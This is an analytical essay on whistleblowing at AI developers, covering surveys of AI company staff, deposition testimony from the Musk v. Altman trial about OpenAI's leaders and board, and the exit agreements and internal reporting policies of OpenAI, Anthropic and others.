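*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers. These figures are ranges because the facts of some cases were unclear. Four of the 30 received death threats. Only 13% had tried to stay anonymous, but this is probably because whistleblowers who try to stay anonymous are less likely to become well known.

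At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, although Beri and Baker note that whistleblowers have an interest in presenting themselves that way. Many who eventually spoke up had hesitated because they doubted that anyone would act on their report. At least two-thirds of the cases involved organizations that had already had a whistleblower.

Half of the 30 made their first report inside the organization, while more than 80% made their last report outside it. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders, cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, which found that three-quarters of people who won SEC rewards had first tried to deal with the problem internally. This is good evidence that whistleblowers don't usually go straight to the authorities. It can't show how often internal reporting works, because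 people whose companies fix the problem have much less reason to go to the SEC. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that SEC rewards are now smaller and that SEC enforcement has fallen.

Famous cases and rewarded tips leave out the ordinary employee who tells a manager about a false expense claim. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, an American research group, tries to reach such people by surveying workers in general. It asks whether they have seen misconduct, reported it and suffered retaliation for doing so. In the United States, 79% of those who had reported misconduct said in 2020 that they had suffered retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017.

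These percentages cover only people who reported misconduct, and they depend on each person's own judgment of what happened afterward. Someone who gets a dull assignment after complaining may be right or wrong about the reason. Managers' behavior alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase in three years. The share of witnesses who reported misconduct also rose, from 69% to 86%, but it would probably have fallen if retaliation were spreading and scaring people into silence.

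Surveys that ask people what they would do also poorly predict how many employees will speak up. A 2005 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, which combined 26 samples with 18,781 people, found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to people's intention to blow the whistle than to whether they actually did it. Workplace characteristics seemed to be the best predictor of who would suffer retaliation.

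A lack of internal reports can also mislead a board. AIWI cites a 2020 study by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. This may be because companies that hear about problems early can fix them before a regulator or a court steps in. But well-run companies may also have more trusting employees and fewer legal problems, in which case encouraging more reports would not by itself prevent a lawsuit. Either way, directors who see no reports should ask whether employees know how to make one.

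### What AI company staff have told surveyors

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, has tried to ask that question at the leading AI developers. Its founder, Karl Koch, discussed early results of its first survey in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode from 2025. He said that 55% of respondents did not know their company had a policy for reporting concerns, although the company said it did. Most had received no training on the subject. At that time OpenAI was the only major AI company to publish its policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

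About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. All of them doubted that the government would understand a report or act on it, and more than 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers. These answers suggest that AI staff may stay quiet as much from uncertainty and a sense of futility as from fear. For example, someone who can't tell whether a strange test result is dangerous has an honest reason to wait before reporting it.

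Some respondents were also afraid. One expected subtle consequences for using the official channels, though not dismissal, and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Koch said he had paraphrased the comments he read out. AIWI also reports a former insider's claim that managers automatically found out who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, it could discourage employees from taking the training.

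The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, faced this uncertainty himself when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. By his account, he became worried that its safety measures were ineffective. He took his concerns to the board, and OpenAI removed him from the testing program. Because the company had refused to answer most of his questions, its controls had seemed worse to him than he later concluded they were. Labenz is a sympathetic interviewer, since he has donated to AIWI and signed its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

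AIWI recruited respondents by sharing a separate survey link for each company through its network, and later through a public appeal. It collected no names. Its campaign page describes the results in general terms, such as "a large share of insiders", and doesn't say how many people responded. Without that number, readers can't tell how precise the results are. If 20 people had answered, 55% would mean 11 of them, and sampling error alone could leave the true share anywhere between about a third and three-quarters. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people in the world have a full enough view of the most serious risks to report them, so even a successful survey of this group would be small.

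More volunteers would not necessarily solve the problem, because people with a grievance may be more eager to answer. For example, a company might have 1,000 employees, of whom 200 distrust the reporting system. If 10% of those 200 answer a survey but only 1% of the others do, 20 of the 28 respondents will distrust the system. That is 71% of respondents, compared with 20% of all employees.

The survey could also understate the problem. The most frightened employees may refuse to answer anything about whistleblowing, especially if they think their employer is watching. People who answer a survey from a whistleblowing charity also probably know more about the subject than their colleagues, so the share of all AI staff who don't know about their company's policy could be higher than 55%.

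*Call on AI Companies*, AIWI's campaign announcement, concedes that some reporting systems may work relatively well, but that neither insiders nor AIWI know whether they do. AIWI asks companies to publish how many reports they receive, what happens to them and how many people complain of retaliation. Those figures would be more useful than another survey of volunteers, though they would still be self-reported.

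AIWI has also collected 22 cases of people who spoke up, from more than 70 it reviewed. Six cases involve named people, and the other 16 come from anonymous accounts given to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. All six named people tried internal channels first, and AIWI says each of their cases led to some change at the company. Three of the six founded organizations, and one still works for the company they spoke up about. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

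The collection shows what can happen to whistleblowers but not what usually happens, because AIWI chose the cases and a warning that changed nothing is less likely to become well known. Some of the named cases, such as Krupski's, have little to do with the companies that build the most capable models. Another is that of Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents from Facebook. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, possibly because they have more problems or because reporters pay them more attention. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts.

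One of those accounts may help explain why AI staff are so hard to survey. According to that account, OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and email to work out which employees had seen information that later leaked. A company can have good reasons to look for leaks, but employees who know about such a tool may not believe that any message is private. At Nokia, people avoided putting their true feelings in emails because they suspected that the company was monitoring them.

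AIWI's 2026 survey is more careful than its first. An ethics board at Coventry University approved it, and it is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questions take about five minutes, and respondents don't have to say where they work. AIWI plans to publish a report but says it won't rank the companies, so employees have less reason to exaggerate their company's strengths or faults.

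To keep out impostors, AIWI includes trivial questions that only someone inside the industry should be able to answer, and looks for inconsistent responses. This should catch a careless prankster, but not a former employee with a grudge or a manager who wants the company to look good. AIWI also checks responses by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises earlier on the same page that it collects no metadata. Nervous employees who read the whole page may well decide not to take part.

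## Sworn testimony about OpenAI's leadership and its board

Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI's leaders dealt with its board comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit. In January 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including partial depositions from 2025 by Altman, Murati, the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes long excerpts. Jurors in Oakland, California, watched some of the depositions on video at the trial, which lasted from late April to May 18, 2026. The witnesses described something resembling each of the four links in the claim about candor, but they knew much more about some links than others.

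### What the directors found out late

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

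This is a mild form of the fourth link. The directors lacked a fact they needed, but nobody had told them anything false. An executive who expected little of a launch might innocently fail to mention it. Toner drew a harsher conclusion, that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board oversee the company.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had finished reviewing it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, report that Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the test. As McCauley was leaving, an employee took her aside and asked whether she had heard about "the breach" in India.

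That employee did speak up, which counts against the third link, but the warning reached a director only because two people happened to talk after a meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored", and staff who have an experience like that can conclude that reporting is futile. It is less clear how much danger the missing review added. Toner said there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

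Murati's testimony about a legal waiver concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the same model. It is the clearest example of the first link, because Altman's alleged statement was specific and one question to Jason Kwon, the lawyer, was enough to cast doubt on it. The alleged statement had little effect on the review. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that Murati made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, still claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If Murati is right, Molo was wrong. The mismatch between Kwon's account and Altman's doesn't prove that anyone lied, since one of them may have misunderstood the other.

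News reports have sometimes confused these two incidents. An article on Sarkari Forms says McCauley described a false claim about legal approval for GPT-4 Turbo before "its launch in India", but the India test and the waiver are separate matters in the deposition excerpts that Heath published.

Toner's other examples had less to do with safety. In April 2023, Altman emailed the board to suggest that Adam D'Angelo step down as a director because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo ran Quora, whose product Poe used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora wasn't doing. When Toner objected, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

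Toner persuaded Altman to discuss those problems with D'Angelo first. She testified that she later learned he had never done so, or had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active, which would mean that even a board member risked removal for asking questions.

At a dinner, founders and investors from outside OpenAI asked D'Angelo how OpenAI's startup fund worked, so he emailed the board to find out. Toner said the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. This worried her partly because he was supposed to be an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

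### Why Sutskever hid his memo

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he agreed that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After several directors left, he took his concerns to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots.

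Sutskever sent the three directors a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and turning them against each other. He thought the board should fire Altman. He also sent the directors a critical memo about Brockman.

Sutskever didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. These precautions are good evidence for the third link because they show how a senior insider behaved at the time, not just what he said two years later. If a co-founder on the board thought an open complaint would fail, a junior tester could easily have thought so too. But Sutskever may have misjudged the danger, as employees sometimes do. When a lawyer asked what he feared from a leak, he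 called it "a generalized concern".

Part of the memo accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave him critical feedback. The accusation is also relevant to the third link, but Sutskever hadn't checked it. The memo mentioned a colleague, Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman, but Sutskever never spoke to her about it.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, got Sutskever to admit that much of his memo was secondhand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had written that Altman lost his job running the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after talking to Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, whom Sutskever didn't ask about it. He also repeated Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, without asking Brockman. He hadn't asked Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo waiver,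 and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

Some of the memo described indecision more than lying, though indecision can also do a lot of damage. When Eddy asked what lie Altman had told in one episode, Sutskever said Altman had given two people conflicting accounts of how the company would be run. Another complaint was that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected demands from Dario Amodei, then a senior colleague and now the head of Anthropic.

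Sutskever didn't take back his accusations. He said he had learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned that "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation". The secrecy had made such an investigation harder, because Altman couldn't correct mistakes in a memo he had never seen, and Sutskever risked alerting Altman if he asked many colleagues about it.

### McCauley's evidence that others copied Altman

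McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had been on the board since 2018, gave the most direct evidence for the second link. She testified that because of Altman's "pattern of lying", people in the company were "copying that behavior", which led to a culture of lying and deceit. She put the lying first and the copying second, as the second link requires. Her statement is also hard to dismiss as office gossip, because she was one of the people responsible for supervising Altman and acted on her concerns by voting to fire him.

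In Heath's version, however, she added the words "as was being reported to me". The quotation that Field and Lopatto (2026) posted during The Verge's live coverage of the trial lacks those words, so she sounds more like an eyewitness in it. The Mendocino Voice also describes her as relaying what the board was hearing. In the passage Heath quotes, she doesn't name anyone who copied Altman or give an example of a copied lie. She also wasn't in the office every day. Sutskever recalled seeing her there about as often as the board met.

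Other kinds of behavior could have produced the same reports. Murati testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". If he did, two executives could each repeat his words honestly and each think the other was lying. Executives who compete for his support might also distort the truth to protect themselves, without having learned to do so from him. At Nokia, middle managers misled their bosses mostly out of fear.

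Nobody has published a dated list of false statements by other executives. Such a list would help separate these explanations. If the executives were imitating Altman, their false statements should have become more common after his own, especially among the people who worked most closely with him.

### Where the information came from

Several people gave the board similar accounts of Altman, but those accounts were not always independent. Suppose three people accuse an executive of lying, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If they witnessed different events and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If two of them are only repeating what the third told them, that chance is 20%.

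| What the directors heard | Where it came from | Link |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had released ChatGPT | Twitter, in Toner's case | 4: decisions without the facts |
| The India test had gone ahead without a full review | An employee who spoke to McCauley | 4: decisions without the facts |
| Altman owned the startup fund | Emails after outsiders questioned D'Angelo | 4: decisions without the facts |
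| Altman had misreported legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots | 1: misleading statements at the top |
| Altman had retaliated against Murati | Sutskever's memo, which relied on Murati's material | 3: a cost for speaking up |
| Other people were copying Altman | Reports to McCauley | 2: imitation |

The first three items did not depend on Murati, and they are mainly omissions. The evidence that directors lacked information is therefore stronger than the evidence that Altman lied to them.

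The board also complained that Altman had misrepresented a director. In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. According to Field and Lopatto, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, but that director denied saying so. The director was McCauley, who agreed in her deposition that Altman had misrepresented her. She knew what she had said herself, but relied on Sutskever for what Altman had told him.

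Dario Amodei's account of an earlier dispute is also independent of Murati's screenshots. According to Farrow and Marantz, he found a clause in a contract with Microsoft that allowed Microsoft to block OpenAI from merging with another company. Altman denied that the clause existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he doesn't remember this. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

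Farrow and Marantz found no single piece of conclusive evidence in Sutskever's or Amodei's documents. They describe many alleged deceptions that people might dismiss individually, such as offering the same job to two people. These allegations fit the first link, which concerns small matters, but the case against Altman therefore depends on how many of them are true.

### Five days in November 2023

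The board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the board said his lack of candor was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Brockman quit in protest. Murati became interim chief executive and soon tried to rehire Altman, although her screenshots had helped make the case against him. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

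The directors' testimony supports her criticism of the process. Toner acknowledged that they had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files or consulted Microsoft. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner told them that this outcome could be consistent with the company's mission.

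That weekend, the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, which Toner considered worth exploring and Sutskever strongly opposed. The accusations against Altman may still be true, but a board that secretly gathers evidence, gives a vague reason for firing its CEO and then talks to a competitor will have trouble convincing anyone that it acted fairly.

McCauley said the directors received reports that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". By Monday, 700 employees were threatening to leave unless Altman returned, Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees late that year. The board agreed on November 21 to take Altman back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the old directors to stay.

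The threat shows how much the staff wanted Altman back, but it is weaker evidence that they considered him honest. Sutskever had given the memo only to the independent directors and perhaps Murati, so few employees could have known what was in it. Sutskever himself signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed.

Employees also stood to lose money. eDiscovery Today's *Sam Altman May Control* (2026), which summarizes The New Yorker's reporting, recounts that the venture firm Thrive put an investment in OpenAI on hold and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. In text messages at the time, Lightcap estimated that buying out employees' shares would cost $25 billion, not counting Sutskever's. That averages more than $30 million for each of 770 people, although early employees probably held far more than most.

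The revolt also can't show whether employees felt free to criticize Altman. Seven hundred of them were willing to defy the board, but joining nearly all your colleagues in supporting a popular boss takes less courage than telling him on your own that he is wrong.

### Altman's answer

Altman testified on May 12, 2026, and disputed what his accusers had told the jury about his honesty. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he spoke of "misunderstandings", criticized the board's handling of his removal and said he had not been trying to deceive the board. He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations.

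Complaints from Altman's critics suggest that he may have been avoiding conflict rather than deliberately deceiving people. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Sutskever and Murati complained before his firing about his "conflict-averse management style". Murati testified that he told people what they wanted to hear and put off controversial decisions, and that this continued after his return. A manager who hates saying no might promise two people the same job to avoid refusing either of them.

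Conflict avoidance could account for many of the contradictions in Sutskever's memo. It less obviously explains the alleged statement about the legal department, because Altman was reporting someone else's decision and a quick check could expose a mistake. A misunderstanding could still explain that statement. It is also unclear why avoiding conflict would keep him from telling the board about the startup fund, unless he expected the directors to object.

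Employees who rely on a chief executive's word about a safety review face much the same risk whether he is lying or avoiding an argument, but the remedies differ. If he is avoiding arguments, it may help to put decisions in writing and send them to everyone involved at once. A chief executive who deliberately misleads people could try to keep the important decisions out of those messages, so the board would also need ways to check with staff directly.

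### What the WilmerHale review concluded

After Altman's return, the new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings.

WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. It found that the board had the authority to fire him and had accurately described its reasons, but had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. It also concluded that "his conduct did not mandate removal". The published summary doesn't settle whether he misled the directors, because the board could have accurately described its loss of trust and still been wrong about him.

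The firm also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision. This seems to conflict with McCauley's deposition, in which a lawyer listed six issues and she agreed that each had played a part. Three involved safety reviews: the India test, the GPT-4 Turbo waiver, and a statement by Altman that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. A fourth was the directors' failure to add an AI safety expert to the board. Toner blamed this partly on Altman, testifying that he had dragged his feet and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead.

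Both accounts may be true. The directors may have lost confidence in what Altman told them about safety reviews without thinking that any particular product was dangerous. McCauley said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Someone who read only OpenAI's summary could easily conclude that the dispute had nothing to do with safety.

The full findings are not public, and accounts differ on whether WilmerHale ever wrote them down. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) mentions that the lawyers submitted a report. But according to eDiscovery Today, they gave only oral briefings, which some employees criticized. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received those briefings. An unnamed person, described by the reporters as having direct knowledge, called this "an absolute, outright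 lie". Even a confidential written report would have made it much easier to settle what the directors had learned.

Former insiders also disagreed about who should have overseen the review. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, and she thought Taylor himself might have raised concerns about a conflict when the old board considered him as a director. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers' independence, though he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. When the review ended, OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

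### Why the verdict didn't settle who was honest

The nine jurors took two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reports that their verdict was only advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Before the trial, The Republic explained that his fraud claims had a three-year limit, so the date of the alleged deceit mattered.

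The judge had said that the trial came down to whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But the jurors decided that Musk had filed his claims too late, so they didn't have to choose between Altman and his accusers. The verdict therefore neither cleared Altman of lying nor found that he had lied.

Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund, not of misleading directors about safety reviews. Axios reported during the trial that his lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Even if Musk had sued in time, a ruling on what the leaders owed him might have left the questions about the India test and the legal waiver unresolved.

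### What testimony in a fight between rivals can prove

Musk and Altman run competing AI companies, and Axios' *Musk vs. Altman is about what we don't already know* (2026) argued that exposing damaging information about each other mattered more than the verdict. This rivalry affected what the public heard, because lawyers choose their questions to win a case. For example, a lawyer worded McCauley's six reasons for firing Altman, using "misrepresentation" in some of them, and she mostly answered "yes".

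Many of the witnesses had something to gain or lose. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats when Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever had founded their own AI companies. Sutskever's interests conflicted, because he also owned OpenAI shares, worth about $4 billion when the board fired Altman, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

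Testimony is most convincing when it goes against the interests of the witness or of the side that called them. Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of lying, although he still had a financial stake in OpenAI. Toner admitted that the board had not heard Altman out. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on preparing for more capable AI, testified for Musk that the company had become more focused on products and that its new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. But she acknowledged that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Her testimony was mainly about priorities, so it adds little to the evidence on dishonesty.

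Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer showed documents contradicting Musk's own testimony. Musk's credibility problems don't make his witnesses less truthful.

Testimony can establish who told whom what, particularly when both sides agree or dated messages support it. It rarely shows how common a habit was in a company with hundreds of employees. Most of these witnesses were executives or directors, who could describe what happened among OpenAI's leaders. Ordinary employees could say much more about whether staff stopped reporting problems, but OpenAI's exit agreements had discouraged some former employees from criticizing it publicly.

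The lawsuit also exposed far more of OpenAI's files than its competitors'. Musk failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, but Anthropic's and Google's leaders did not face the same examination. Fraud researchers have a similar problem when they can study only the companies that regulators caught. OpenAI may have been less candid than its competitors, or the difference may only be that it had a co-founder who was angry and could afford to sue. Finding out would require asking the other companies' directors how they learned about launches at their own companies.

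## Exit agreements, reporting channels and whistleblower law

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. Even telling someone that the agreement existed would violate it. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms that month, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her account. The ban covered criticism based entirely on public facts, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI.

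### The price of refusing to sign

The shares were vested equity, meaning employees had already earned them by working at the company. Business Insider notes that tech workers often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity, which can make up most of their pay. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign the company's exit agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who campaign for stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he had nearly $2 million of vested equity at stake. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreement's terms.

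The threat of losing vested equity can silence people even if the company never carries it out, and Altman said that OpenAI never had. Someone with $2 million in equity who sees a 10% chance of losing it by speaking up faces an expected loss of $200,000, and usually gets nothing in return.

### What the executives said they knew

Altman apologized the day after Vox's first article. He said of the equity provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. Vox reported the message, and Hasnain quotes that report on a personal page.

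Vox then published documents that made both statements harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter under which people with vested units, OpenAI's form of equity, were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Altman's signature was on incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents as a sign that Altman did know.

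The letter is stronger evidence against Kwon than the incorporation papers are against Altman, because the sentence in the letter is short and plain, while a chief executive may well sign long legal documents without reading them. Neither signature proves what the signer had read. Todor Markov, one of twelve former employees who asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit (Fortune, 2025), accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he knew.

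If Markov is right, a leader made a misleading statement, which is the first link in the claim about candor. If Altman told the truth, his company threatened departing employees for about five years and nobody made sure that he knew, which would be a serious failure of upward reporting. An email explaining the provision to him, or a draft with his comments on it, would help settle which account is true.

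OpenAI removed the provision and said it was contacting former employees to release them from the non-disparagement terms.

Anthropic had used milder terms. In July 2024, one of its founders acknowledged that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, but said it had never tied them to vested equity. The founder said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce existing ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. People who had signed were also free to disclose that they had done so, which some agreements had left unclear.

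Severance is normally extra money, so an employee who refuses to sign an exit agreement gives up a payment they have not yet earned. Departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity that had already vested. Anthropic promised not to enforce its old non-disparagement terms, but only for safety concerns, so a cautious former employee might still want a written release.

### How a gag on leavers affects the people who stay

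An exit agreement can keep information from the board, even though it doesn't stop a current employee from telling a manager about a bad test result. Someone who has just left is often a useful witness, because their old boss can no longer demote them or give them dull work. OpenAI's directors learned who owned its startup fund only after outsiders asked one of them about it over dinner. A former employee bound by the exit terms would have taken a risk by raising the subject.

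The secrecy also meant that current employees couldn't tell whether a respected colleague who left without explanation had quit over a dangerous model or for a better job. Those who knew about the terms may have avoided making enemies, since they would depend on the company's goodwill when they left. These effects are plausible given how the terms worked, but measuring them would require asking former employees what they held back and from whom.

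### What insiders asked for in 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers objected to confidentiality agreements so broad that they kept people from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because many of the dangers the signers feared were not illegal.

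The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- They would set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- They would let current and former employees discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

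The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. LawAI warns that an overly broad right to disclose could let competitors obtain secrets by hiring away employees, and could spread information about dangerous capabilities. The first request doesn't carry these risks, since people can criticize a company without revealing its secrets.

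A month later, insiders complained to the SEC about a different part of OpenAI's contracts. The nondisclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, according to Transformer. An SEC rule requires such agreements to exempt reports to the agency about securities violations. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators.

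If the complaint was accurate, this restriction could do more harm than the ban on criticism. An employee who asks the employer for permission to contact a regulator reveals that they want to report something, and probably what it is.

### What the companies' own policies cover

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), published in October, told staff that they had a responsibility to speak up about suspected misconduct. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, has a separate category for AI safety concerns. That category covers any good-faith worry that a product could harm customers, other people or society, including failures to follow the Preparedness Framework and gaps in testing.

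Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other policies cover other misconduct, but they were not public when AIWI analyzed the published one. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, describes its reporting rules briefly in its code of ethics, according to *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety.

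| Company | Who can report | What they can report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for it | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | For safety, the compliance team, if ordinary discussion isn't enough |
| Anthropic | Employees, directors and apparently research partners and outside evaluators | Suspected breaches of its safety framework | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
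| Alibaba | Employees | Breaches of the law, its code or related policies | The compliance officer |

Less is public about the other developers. Z.ai, another Chinese company, skipped the whistleblowing section of the institute's survey. In mid-2025, Google DeepMind, xAI and the French developer Mistral had not published a whistleblowing policy, according to *Call on AI Companies*, though they may have published one since. All the companies in AIWI's campaign said they had internal channels and protected people who used them. The Information reports that when AIWI asked one company, which the article does not name, to publish its policy, the company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

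OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, investigates it, and normally updates the person who made it within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may check on that person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. A safety concern goes to the compliance team, which consults experts and decides whether to pass it to senior executives, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Under the policy, this process has no deadline and is not a formal investigation.

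The difference makes sense because an investigator can find out whether someone falsified an expense claim, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. The review has a sensible aim, which is to establish whether the right people are deciding "based on sufficient information". But the directors hear the answer only if the compliance team decides to escalate the concern.

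OpenAI's policy also lists unauthorized disclosures and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. A company with valuable secrets needs such rules, but the rules create a risk for employees who move a conversation to a private app because they think the company is monitoring them. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

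AIWI explains that employees can't enforce promises in a company's internal policies unless the policies explicitly make them enforceable, and that American tech companies usually reserve the right to fire people at will. It also cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws.

That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to the government. If 95 out of 100 whistleblowers report internally and all 100 face the same risk of retaliation, internal whistleblowers would account for about 95% of the retaliation cases.

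### What California law would do for a safety tester

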